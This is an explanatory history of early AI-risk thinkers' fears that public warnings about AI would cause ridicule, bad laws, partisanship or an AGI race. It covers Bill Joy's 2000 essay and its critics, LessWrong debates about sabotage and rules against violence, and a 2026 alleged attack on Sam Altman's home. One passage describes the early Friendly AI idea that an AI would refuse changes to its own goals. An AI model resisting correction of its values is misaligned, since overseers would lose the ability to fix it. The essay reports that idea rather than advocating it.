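# Early fears that public alarm about AI would cause a backlash or speed up a race to AGI

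## The people who worried, and what they were afraid of

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small number of people came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity, even extinction. They called this AI risk. Most of them did not ask governments to restrict the technology, and most did not try to rouse the public against it. They had several reasons, including fears that a campaign might make its organizers look like cranks, produce bad laws, set political parties against each other, or persuade powerful states that advanced AI was a prize worth racing for. Many of them later went public anyway.

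They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Programs of the time did one thing each, such as playing chess or recognizing handwriting. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and the AI researcher Shane Legg thought of it independently in 2002. Legg was helping a former employer, Ben Goertzel, find a title for a book. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title had been "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial.

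### A small community

Many of these people came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement to use technology to extend human lifespans and improve bodies and minds well beyond their present limits. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an insider's history, Muehlhauser (2012) traces much of the discussion to the extropians, a transhumanist mailing list that opened in 1991. Its members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Goertzel, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

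Yudkowsky then started his own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early subscriber recalls that the name reflected a belief that most people cannot reason coherently about a technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, so those who can need somewhere to talk. The subscriber also remembers members arguing over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky persuading many of the others that it would be dangerous.

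In July 2000 Yudkowsky, who was about twenty and had no formal education past high school, founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that its founding mission was to build safe advanced AI, because such a system could do enormous good. They say the institute later stopped trying to bring advanced AI about and turned to the dangers, though they could not date the change.

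Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. Keeping the goals good would be difficult because he and his colleagues expected an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's term for what happens when a machine designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. Such a system might change its own code a million times. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) explains why they thought good goals could survive this. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would judge the pill by the values he has now. An AI that cared about people would likewise refuse any change that would make it stop caring, provided it could foresee the change's effect. On this view, much more depends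 on the few people who write the first such machine than on what everyone else thinks about it.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of a very large gift from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money was enough to fund a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its effort on EU-funded work on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on risks of human extinction, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

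The last of the gathering places was LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky's blog essays as its first content. It covered rationality in general, but Yudkowsky cared about rationality partly because of AI. He thought humanity might get only one attempt at building a superhuman machine, so somebody had to learn to think well about it beforehand.

Few people worked on these risks professionally. In March 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, called FHI the only other major research institute focused largely on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). His own institute had for many years been "little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research", and a $100,000 gift from the investor Peter Thiel in 2006 was large enough that he treated it as a second founding. For most of that decade, the people with salaries would have fitted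 into one seminar room, though Muehlhauser estimated that people had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on these discussions.

### How remote AGI looked

Most outsiders, including most AI researchers, thought these fears were about a machine that nobody was close to building. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organizers asked participants when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these figures alongside a survey that the two ran in 2012 and 2013. Its respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050.

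The comparison with the Dartmouth poll is weak evidence that the field had changed its mind. The later survey asked about a less demanding kind of machine. Only 170 of 549 people replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI, where one would expect to find believers. Müller and Bostrom describe those who pursued general AI directly as a small minority. They also kept the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of their questions, because the words would have tied the survey to certain groups and opinions.

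Leading AI researchers had by then considered the worry, and most were skeptical. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of prominent figures to consider the long-term future of the field. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panelists were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The panelists did want more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion". But one subgroup also proposed outreach to the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". A campaign to alarm the public in 2009 might therefore have met opposition from some of the best-known people in AI.

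In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. He adds that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. So the early fears date from a period that was ending when Bostrom's book came out.

### Futile or harmful

People who opposed asking for a halt to AI often conflated the claim that nobody can halt AI development with the claim that asking for a halt does harm, even if the request fails. The fears covered here are all versions of the second claim.

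Yudkowsky and colleagues give a clear example of the futility claim. Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder, had called in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies. They reply that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it confers would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. This reply doesn't imply that Joy's call did any harm. The paper also raises a separate worry about an "arms race" that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Combined with the premise that public warnings would help start such a race, this worry becomes an argument that warning people does harm whether or not a treaty follows.

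Someone can believe that campaigning for a halt to AI is futile without believing it is harmful, or the reverse. One person might think a halt impossible but see no harm in a petition for one. Another might think that governments might well agree on limits if experts talked to them quietly, and that a public panic would ruin the chance. The difference affects what people should do, because futile campaigning wastes only the campaigner's time, while harmful campaigning hurts other people and should be avoided even by someone with time to spare. The claims also need different evidence, since a single successful halt would refute the claim of futility, but the claim of harm can be tested only by finding out what the warnings caused.

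In practice, people gave these reasons together. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the ones she had heard from people worried about extinction, some of them from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Several are that trying to slow AI would be futile, because a delay would gain only a few years and it would be hard to convince even AI professors of the danger, let alone humanity. Others are that pressure would do harm, either by slowing the most careful companies and leaving the reckless ones ahead, or by antagonizing AI researchers whose friendship was worth having. Grace was writing eight years after the end of the period, and she says she had seen only her own corner of the community, so her list is poor evidence for what anyone thought in 2005. Her description of the mood is still useful. The usual answer to the idea of slowing AI was "of course not", and people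 then tended to avoid the subject, which meant they didn't have to work out which reasons mattered most.

### Three ways of going public

"Going public" can also mean three different things. A person can discuss AI risk openly in a paper, talk or blog post, try to frighten the public so that large numbers of people demand action, or campaign for a law.

The early community discussed AI risk in the open all the time. The Singularity Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a hugely popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, in part to draw readers toward his ideas about rationality. When Muehlhauser listed the outreach that people had done by 2012, he named academic and popular publications, talks, dealings with the media, and approaches to AGI researchers, to people of influence and to philanthropists. Legislation is not on the list. If these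 people were quiet, it was in the sense that they did not seek mass alarm or new laws. (They did hold back some technical work. Muehlhauser says that the Singularity Institute published almost none of its research from 2005 to 2007, partly because it did not want to speed up AGI before the safety work had caught up. That is a worry about helping AI developers, and has little to do with public alarm.)

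Giving a talk on AI risk, frightening the public and campaigning for a law are increasingly risky acts. Someone who gives a talk mostly risks their own reputation. Someone who frightens the public can't control what people do with the fear or which politicians take it up. Someone who campaigns for a law leaves the wording to legislators, and the result may stay in force long after the campaigners have changed their minds. An argument against one of these acts doesn't necessarily count against the others, and treating it as if it did causes a good deal of confusion.

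### Five fears

The worries about harm come down to five.

1. The public will take anyone who asks for limits on AI for an anti-technology radical, and will throw out the warning along with the person.
2. AI researchers, whose help any safety work needs, will lose respect for people who spread alarm about their field.
3. Legislators who do not understand AGI will write rules that enforce mistaken ideas about safety, or that bind careful developers and leave careless ones free.
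4. Once one political side adopts the cause the other will oppose it, and people will judge the question by party.
5. Governments that hear how powerful AGI would be will race to build it first, and each of them will have a reason to cut safety work to gain time.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is an early text on regulation, but the idea of a race is older than the AI risk community. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), traces it to 1966. That year, the novel *Colossus* imagined the United States and the Soviet Union competing to build superintelligent computers, and a writer named Cade argued in earnest that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly come to dominate the world. Cade thought this alone guaranteed that somebody would try to build one sooner or later.

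The fears of ridicule and of a race do not fit together very well, because people who ridicule a warning about AGI don't believe it would be immensely powerful, while states that race to build it do. If belief always led to a race, the expected harm from a warning would be an average of the two harms, weighted by the chance that the audience came to take AGI seriously. That average can't exceed the larger harm, so adding both at full strength overstates the case for silence. The expected harm could also be lower, since a government that takes AGI seriously might take the danger seriously too, as a campaign would hope. In 2006, most of the Dartmouth participants answered "more than 50 years" or "never", so an audience was presumably unlikely to believe a warning, and ridicule was the nearer threat. As AI improved, a race became the more serious one.

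A fair reply is that a warning reaches more than one audience. Professors may ridicule it while a defense ministry takes it seriously, and then both harms happen at once. A state may also race even if it recognizes the danger. In Cade's version, the leaders know they are handing control to a machine, but they go ahead because they would otherwise be at the mercy of a rival who had done so first.

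The fear of bad rules is also in tension with the fears of a party split and a government race to AGI. A legislature has to act to pass bad rules, and a party split often keeps it from acting. A government set on winning a race has little reason to impose any rules on its own developers.

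## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies

In March 2000, four months before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, Bill Joy gave the kind of public warning that people worried about AI would mostly avoid. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student. In an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, a magazine better known for celebrating digital technology, he asked people to stop developing some of the most promising technologies of the new century, including intelligent robots.

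### The argument in *Wired*

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots, and he gave Joy part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy writes in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until someone he respected told him they were a near-term possibility. He had also believed until 1999 that computer chips might stop improving in about 2010, but research on circuits made from single molecules persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, people would probably be building machines a million times as powerful as personal computers were when he wrote, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. He saw only a small step from there to robots that copy themselves.

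Joy's argument centers on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered microbe, molecule-sized machine or robot that can copy itself may become many. Joy applied this to genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, which for him included what others called AI.

Joy then compared these technologies with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Building a nuclear bomb required very rare materials and, at least for a time, closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons programs tended to require large-scale work. Joy thought that a small group, or even one person, could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit,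 and it would be hard to separate the dangerous uses from the commercial ones.

Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous and included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He considered two alternatives. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Humanity could also build defenses. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, but Joy feared that it would malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect.

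Joy cited as a precedent the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention but kept running a large secret biological weapons program. Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. He said it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, whistleblowers, and a code of conduct for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

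If knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger is greater than with nuclear weapons, but a ban is also harder to enforce. Joy did not resolve this difficulty. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, but they have much less to look for when a few people with the right knowledge can work in an ordinary laboratory.

Joy also worried about an arms race over these technologies. He wrote that one was easy to imagine and was "perhaps the greatest risk", because such a race is very hard to end. He took this as a reason to speak early, and regretted that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had started only in 1957, about fifteen years too late to head off the nuclear race. Some people who worried about AI would take the same danger as a reason to keep quiet.

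### The Unabomber's passage

Early in the essay, Joy quoted a long passage about a future in which machines do everything better than people. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Without ever deciding to hand over power, they end up with a society too complicated for humans to run, where switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people do keep control, a small elite holds it and no longer needs everyone else's work.

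Joy then revealed that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. Joy had taken this delayed reveal from Kurzweil's book, where readers learn the name only when they turn the page. He had been handing the book to friends and watching their reactions.

Joy had personal reasons to hate Kaczynski. One of his bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and Kaczynski criminally insane. He also called Kaczynski a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, but added that the label was not enough to dismiss his argument. "I saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage," he wrote. Later in the essay, after describing his career, Joy said he trusted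 it was clear that he was not a Luddite himself.

Joy's essay presents an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, before naming him, so that readers can consider it fairly. That works for people who read the essay in order, but most people first learned of it from a newspaper. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, wrote in the Washington Post that Joy found himself "essentially agreeing, to his horror," with one of the Unabomber's core arguments. In the New York Times, Markoff (2000) reported that Joy "insists he is not a Luddite" and, in the same sentence, that he thought technologists had not adequately addressed the issues Kaczynski raised. Both reports were accurate, but they emphasized the connection to Kaczynski, which Joy had tried to play down with the phrase "this single passage."

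Joy's argument also didn't need the Kaczynski passage. Kaczynski described a slow drift into dependence, whereas Joy's case for relinquishment rests on self-replication and on how little a malicious person would need to do harm. Joy could have supported the claim that machines might displace people with Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whom he quotes soon afterwards. Moravec compared humans facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that died out when northern mammals arrived.

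### Whether anyone could give up a technology

Many of Joy's critics agreed with him about the danger but objected to his remedy and to his taking the matter to the public.

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the extropian movement, answered in May with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised enormous benefits and military power. Governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to the hateful and the power-hungry. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have the best defenses. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher,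 similarly argued in Chaudhry's *Valley to Bill Joy* (2000) that giving up a technology was foolish if other countries might develop it.

More's second argument was that even attempting relinquishment was unethical, because billions of people were suffering from illnesses that the new technologies might cure. He described aging and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that people tolerate only because it has always been with them. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an immense loss. Whether the sacrifice is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk. Most people would accept a long delay in medical progress if relinquishment cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. More thought the reduction would be about zero and that a partial ban would raise the chance of disaster, so in his view Joy was asking the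 sick to give up possible cures without making anyone safer.

Max More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above "mere survival". Further evidence about enforcement would therefore not have ended the disagreement. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome can share his doubts about a ban and still reject his ranking of values.

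In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) was friendlier to Joy. He often defended Joy against people who thought these dangers impossible, and he saw his own disagreement with Joy as one about scale. Kaczynski would have people give up all technology, Joy (as Kurzweil read him) whole fields such as nanotechnology, and Kurzweil only particular designs, an approach he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists might agree, for example, never to build a device that can copy itself in the natural environment. Or they could design devices that must get the instructions for copying from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

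He argued that banning an entire field would push research underground, where no ethics or regulation would restrain it and where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. Nanotechnology was the result of a trend toward smaller parts in every branch of engineering, so a government could not cancel it like a single project.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that defenses against them had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks, and he thought people would respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale. But programmers learned to stop viruses by suffering thousands of them, and nobody can learn that way from an accident that kills everyone the first time. Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment all come from nanotechnology. He did not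 name an AI design that researchers should refuse to build, though he listed machines more intelligent than people among Joy's three dangers.

(Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski in this reply as well. He attributed a paragraph on how the good and bad parts of technology depend on each other to "one observer", then named him and agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled.)

### Whether society would adapt

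John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left people out of his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, published in the business magazine *The Industry Standard*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled the forecasts of the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw an apocalypse. Neither came about. Protesters, environmentalists, worried scientists, regulators and treaties slowed nuclear development to a crawl. The same seemed to be happening to genetically modified crops. The industry had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but Monsanto had since suspended its research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting modified food.

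Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the remaining steps as easy once somebody takes the first. Joy, for example, had gone from short molecules that copy themselves to a species of robots. They thought worries about robots were premature, since robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old. That judgment was reasonable in 2000 and is badly out of date now, but their argument about society does not depend on it.

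That argument supports public warnings more than it undermines them, because if protesters and regulators slowed nuclear power, then alarm had an effect. Brown and Duguid likewise claimed that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells helped prevent the futures they predicted, because people who have heard a warning can act on it. Malthus had predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid called such warnings "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and included Joy's. They criticized him for giving little thought to how society would respond, but concluded that people should be grateful to him.

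The pattern may not carry over to AI risk. Brown and Duguid's list of nuclear power's opponents includes the neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, who had seen accidents. But Joy argued that people might not get to react to an accident.

### Who cheered and who objected

The press covered the essay immediately. Besides the two newspaper reports, Reuters described a "nightmare world" in which very intelligent machines drive humanity to extinction. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had appeared on CNN and at several Aspen Institute forums. Joy spoke at Harvard in May, and The Harvard Crimson reported that one listener complimented him by calling him a heretic against the religion of growth.

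Chaudhry described Silicon Valley as skeptical, and Joy told her that there had been no broad outpouring of concern within his own industry. "Ordinary people seem more able to get the point," he said. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, and that he thought they did so because change frightened them.

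*Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on the extropians' mailing list, gives the best evidence of how ordinary readers reacted. It describes the responses from 85 people that *Wired* printed over about ten pages of its July issue. The poster had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here", but was disappointed to find that most were generally favorable and that many shared the forebodings of Joy and even of the Unabomber. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of Joy's stepping up "like a responsible adult". The novelist Vernor Vinge was more doubtful, and thought it probably a bad idea to give up a technology if the police would need it to enforce the ban. The magazine's editors presumably chose which letters to print, and people who write to *Wired* are not a representative sample of the public, but the letters suggest that many readers took Joy seriously.

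The extropians responded faster and much more harshly. By the early hours of 14 March, the day after the magazine went on sale, their list had a thread titled "Luddites are everywhere!" In it John Clark called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it sad to see such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. A long reply, *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), called the essay powerful but one-sided. It faulted Joy for dwelling on how much was at stake and neglecting the odds, as many people had just done with the Y2K computer bug, and for ignoring the poor people who would die if growth stopped. Its author thought the proposal so outlandish that it was unlikely to go anywhere. In *Bill Joy* (2000), Fehlinger, who had read only the newspaper coverage, resented Joy's comparison of his essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

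Clements (2000) disagreed in the same thread. He expected the essay to be a "watershed event" because it would show the public that "This Stuff is Real", and he thought it was about time the general press had the debate. He also wrote that the most important piece of information in any technical race is that the thing can be done, meaning that biology had already shown self-replicating machines to be possible. Applied to AGI, the same point is most of the argument for keeping quiet, because people who are persuaded by a warning also learn that AGI is possible.

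### What the worriers could learn from it

Someone worried about AI in 2001 could have concluded from this that a famous engineer's warning had drawn great attention and gotten him called a Luddite, but had led to no policy. None of the replies described here states this conclusion explicitly.

Of the replies to Joy, More's came nearest to the fear that public alarm would cause a backlash. He wrote that somebody in Joy's position should study earlier work "before scaring a public already unreasonably afraid of some advanced technologies", and that fear-mongering could only slow progress. He then went to the press himself with *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), a press release for "various media". But More feared that alarm would delay technologies he wanted sooner. Somebody who expects AGI to kill everyone might welcome that delay, and would need other grounds to object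 to public alarm. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) found the threats "more or less real" and the remedies unworkable. He was criticizing Joy's policy, which leaves open whether Joy should have gone public.

The dates also suggest that the extropians didn't learn to distrust public warnings from Joy's treatment. They condemned his essay within about a day, before anyone could have known how the public would react. Their objections came from what they already believed about progress and bans. The episode may have confirmed a view that many of them held and influenced people who came to the subject later.

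Each part of the supposed lesson also needs qualification. Joy did get attention, much of it respectful, but he had a reputation that an unknown researcher publishing the same essay would have lacked. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged readers of a mailing list on technology and politics to take a serious look at the essay, saying that Joy was no nut and had "reputation capital to burn".

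Most of those who called Joy a Luddite already opposed limits on technology. Markoff reported Joy's denial that he was one, and Brown and Duguid, who disagreed with Joy, opened by saying he was "No luddite". Critics of technology did use his name. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, reported on an advertisement that cited Joy's "grave doubts" and called him one of the few major scientists to be openly critical.

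No government adopted relinquishment, but this is weak evidence that public warnings cannot change policy, because Joy had barely proposed a policy. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the technologies, Joy talked briefly about Sun's efforts to be ethical and then said, "I'm trailing off here." He published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon after the essay. In a later interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss 2003), Joy wished that the list had received more attention and said that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions in it. He may well have been right, but leaving them out also meant that the essay gave legislators no proposal to vote on.

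### What Joy did next

Joy left Sun in September 2003. That autumn he told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, though the title was *Wired*'s. His one regret about the text was the passage from Kaczynski, the Unabomber, because people who read the essay on the web could not easily tell Kaczynski's words from his. He described himself as "hoist by my own device". Some readers thought he had written the passage himself, which did him some harm, though of a simpler kind than a charge of extremism.

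Joy had by then written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was meant to alert people to the danger, but he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made it unnecessary. The second was meant to say what people should do, but he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. He had also become wary of relying on governments. His 2000 essay had called for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. In 2003 he said that centralized strategies do not work and that scientists would have to police themselves, with encouragement from international organizations. When Reiss asked what would get scientists to accept being told what to do, Joy answered "Catastrophe."

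Joy returned to the subject in a TED talk. Summing up the talk in *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) wrote that Joy thinks people can't pick the future but can steer it.

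## The fear of being taken for anti-technology radicals

Bill Joy came to regret quoting the Unabomber, but he could have made his case without the quotation. People who warn that AI may kill everyone have a harder problem, because their warning can seem to call for violence. Listeners may wonder why someone who believes a few engineers are about to kill billions of people doesn't stop them by any means available. A person who replies that violence would be wrong may sound insincere, but hesitating to say so sounds dangerous.

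The rest of the argument is that one of the many people who hear the warning will eventually attack an AI researcher, or at least talk about it, and that the public will then treat everyone who gives the warning as a potential terrorist and stop listening to any of them.

Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. High stakes don't by themselves justify violence. An attack that would not prevent the catastrophe gains nothing, however bad the catastrophe is, and most people think some acts are wrong even when they would work. The prediction that somebody will turn violent anyway is much stronger, since it takes only one person, who may reason badly. We would need evidence to know whether the public would then blame everyone else who gave the warning.

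An early critic of the Singularity Institute thought the blame would be deserved. The critic imagined somebody claiming, without good grounds, that a button on your phone will set off a bomb, and alarmed bystanders throwing you to the ground. The critic argued that the person who made the claim would be held responsible even if they had never asked anyone to hurt you, and that the same applies to people who make dramatic claims about AI. But the example depends on the claim being unjustified. If there were good evidence of a bomb, most people would be glad that somebody had spoken up, so the example can't settle who is to blame when people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

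### The sabotage thread of 2012

LessWrong users argued about most of these fears in 2012, in a thread called *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. Two investors had just put $15 million into Vicarious, an AI startup. The user who started the thread feared a wave of similar projects with no strong incentive to be safe, and asked for ideas. Another user wondered how close AGI would have to be before readers favored an "ecoterrorist strategy", and whether the Singularity Institute should put more of its resources into sabotage.

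Most of the replies were hostile, and several were about reputation. One reader wrote that such comments made it more likely that LessWrong was home to "some crazy dangerous doomsday cult". The reader still thought this improbable, but would probably leave if the attitude spread. Another predicted that if anyone associated with the forum did anything to hinder research, the community would get "a crank label" at best and the attention of the FBI at worst. Someone replied sarcastically that it was apparently better to let an AI turn the universe into paperclips than to have people think poorly of LessWrong.

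The sarcasm had a point, because if a bad reputation were the only drawback of sabotage, it could hardly outweigh human extinction. Other users therefore argued that sabotage would fail. One conceded that if a dangerous AI were certain to go online within days, everybody would have a duty to stop it by any means possible. But this user thought nobody would ever get such a clear warning, because researchers who knew their machine was dangerous wouldn't build it. The user added that saboteurs could not target every project in the world and would drive the research underground. The user preferred to spread awareness of the danger and finish the theory of Friendly AI in time.

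One user stated the fear most plainly in a reply that predicted the public would side with any company that saboteurs attacked. People might then "lump everybody warning against risky AGI under the 'terrorist' label", much as fear of terrorists had turned into prejudice against Middle Easterners in general.

This user still favored a public campaign. In the same thread they proposed that hundreds of volunteers in business suits, covered in happy-face stickers, ask strangers whether they had seen a runaway robot and then hand out pamphlets on AGI safety. They also noted with approval that when many people fear something, they tend to push for regulation. Worry about guilt by association is a good reason to shun violence and talk of violence, but avoiding a peaceful campaign requires a further reason, such as a belief that campaigns lead to violence.

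### Rules about violence, and the Greenpeace problem

In December 2012 a LessWrong user posted about violence and withdrew the post after other users objected. Yudkowsky then proposed letting moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. He reasoned that such talk makes violence more likely and makes LessWrong look bad, and that many other message boards had similar rules without ill effects. He added that discussing a crime on the internet would do more harm than good even if the crime were a good idea.

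Several users disliked the appeal to appearances. One was troubled that the usual reasons given against violence seemed to be that it was bad publicity and that nobody should say otherwise in public. Another suggested refusing to discuss such proposals for a different reason, "because we're not assholes."

The objection is strong even for someone who cares only about reputation. A group that secretly approved of violence would also want to look respectable, so a ban justified by appearances can't reassure an outsider. One user similarly argued that if a commenter on a blog called for killing Jews, the blogger would better convince readers of his good intentions by refuting the comment than by silently deleting it. The critics did give rather little attention to Yudkowsky's claim that talk of violence makes violence more likely, which is a concern for the possible victims.

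A related fear concerned support from nonviolent activists. In 2013 a LessWrong user argued that MIRI's top priority should be a short, non-technical document to persuade large numbers of people that AI was dangerous. Another user replied that winning over people in the environmental group Greenpeace might lead the public to associate concern about AI with Luddites. But a movement that shuns Greenpeace gives up people who know how to run a campaign, whereas it loses nothing by shunning bombers.

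These were mostly comments by forum users, many of them anonymous. They show that the worry was familiar by 2012, but not how many people kept quiet because of it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, an attack of the kind these users had feared targeted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The attack injured nobody. Police found him with a document, "Your Last Warning", that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

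The suspect's document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). On the chat platform Discord, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he wrote "it's time to actually act" in the months before the attack.

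Some of his messages were on a server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in developing advanced AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI also said he had no role in the group and had attended none of its events.

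He had also posted on the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. According to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after somebody told him it would.

Both groups thus had rules much like the one Yudkowsky proposed in 2012, and both enforced them. The rules kept open calls for violence off their forums but evidently did not change the suspect's mind. After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting the suspect's messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

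In May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder. The charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison, according to Newsday (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If he was psychotic, what he had read could still have influenced him, but his case would be a poor guide to how warnings about AI affect most people.

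### Who took the blame

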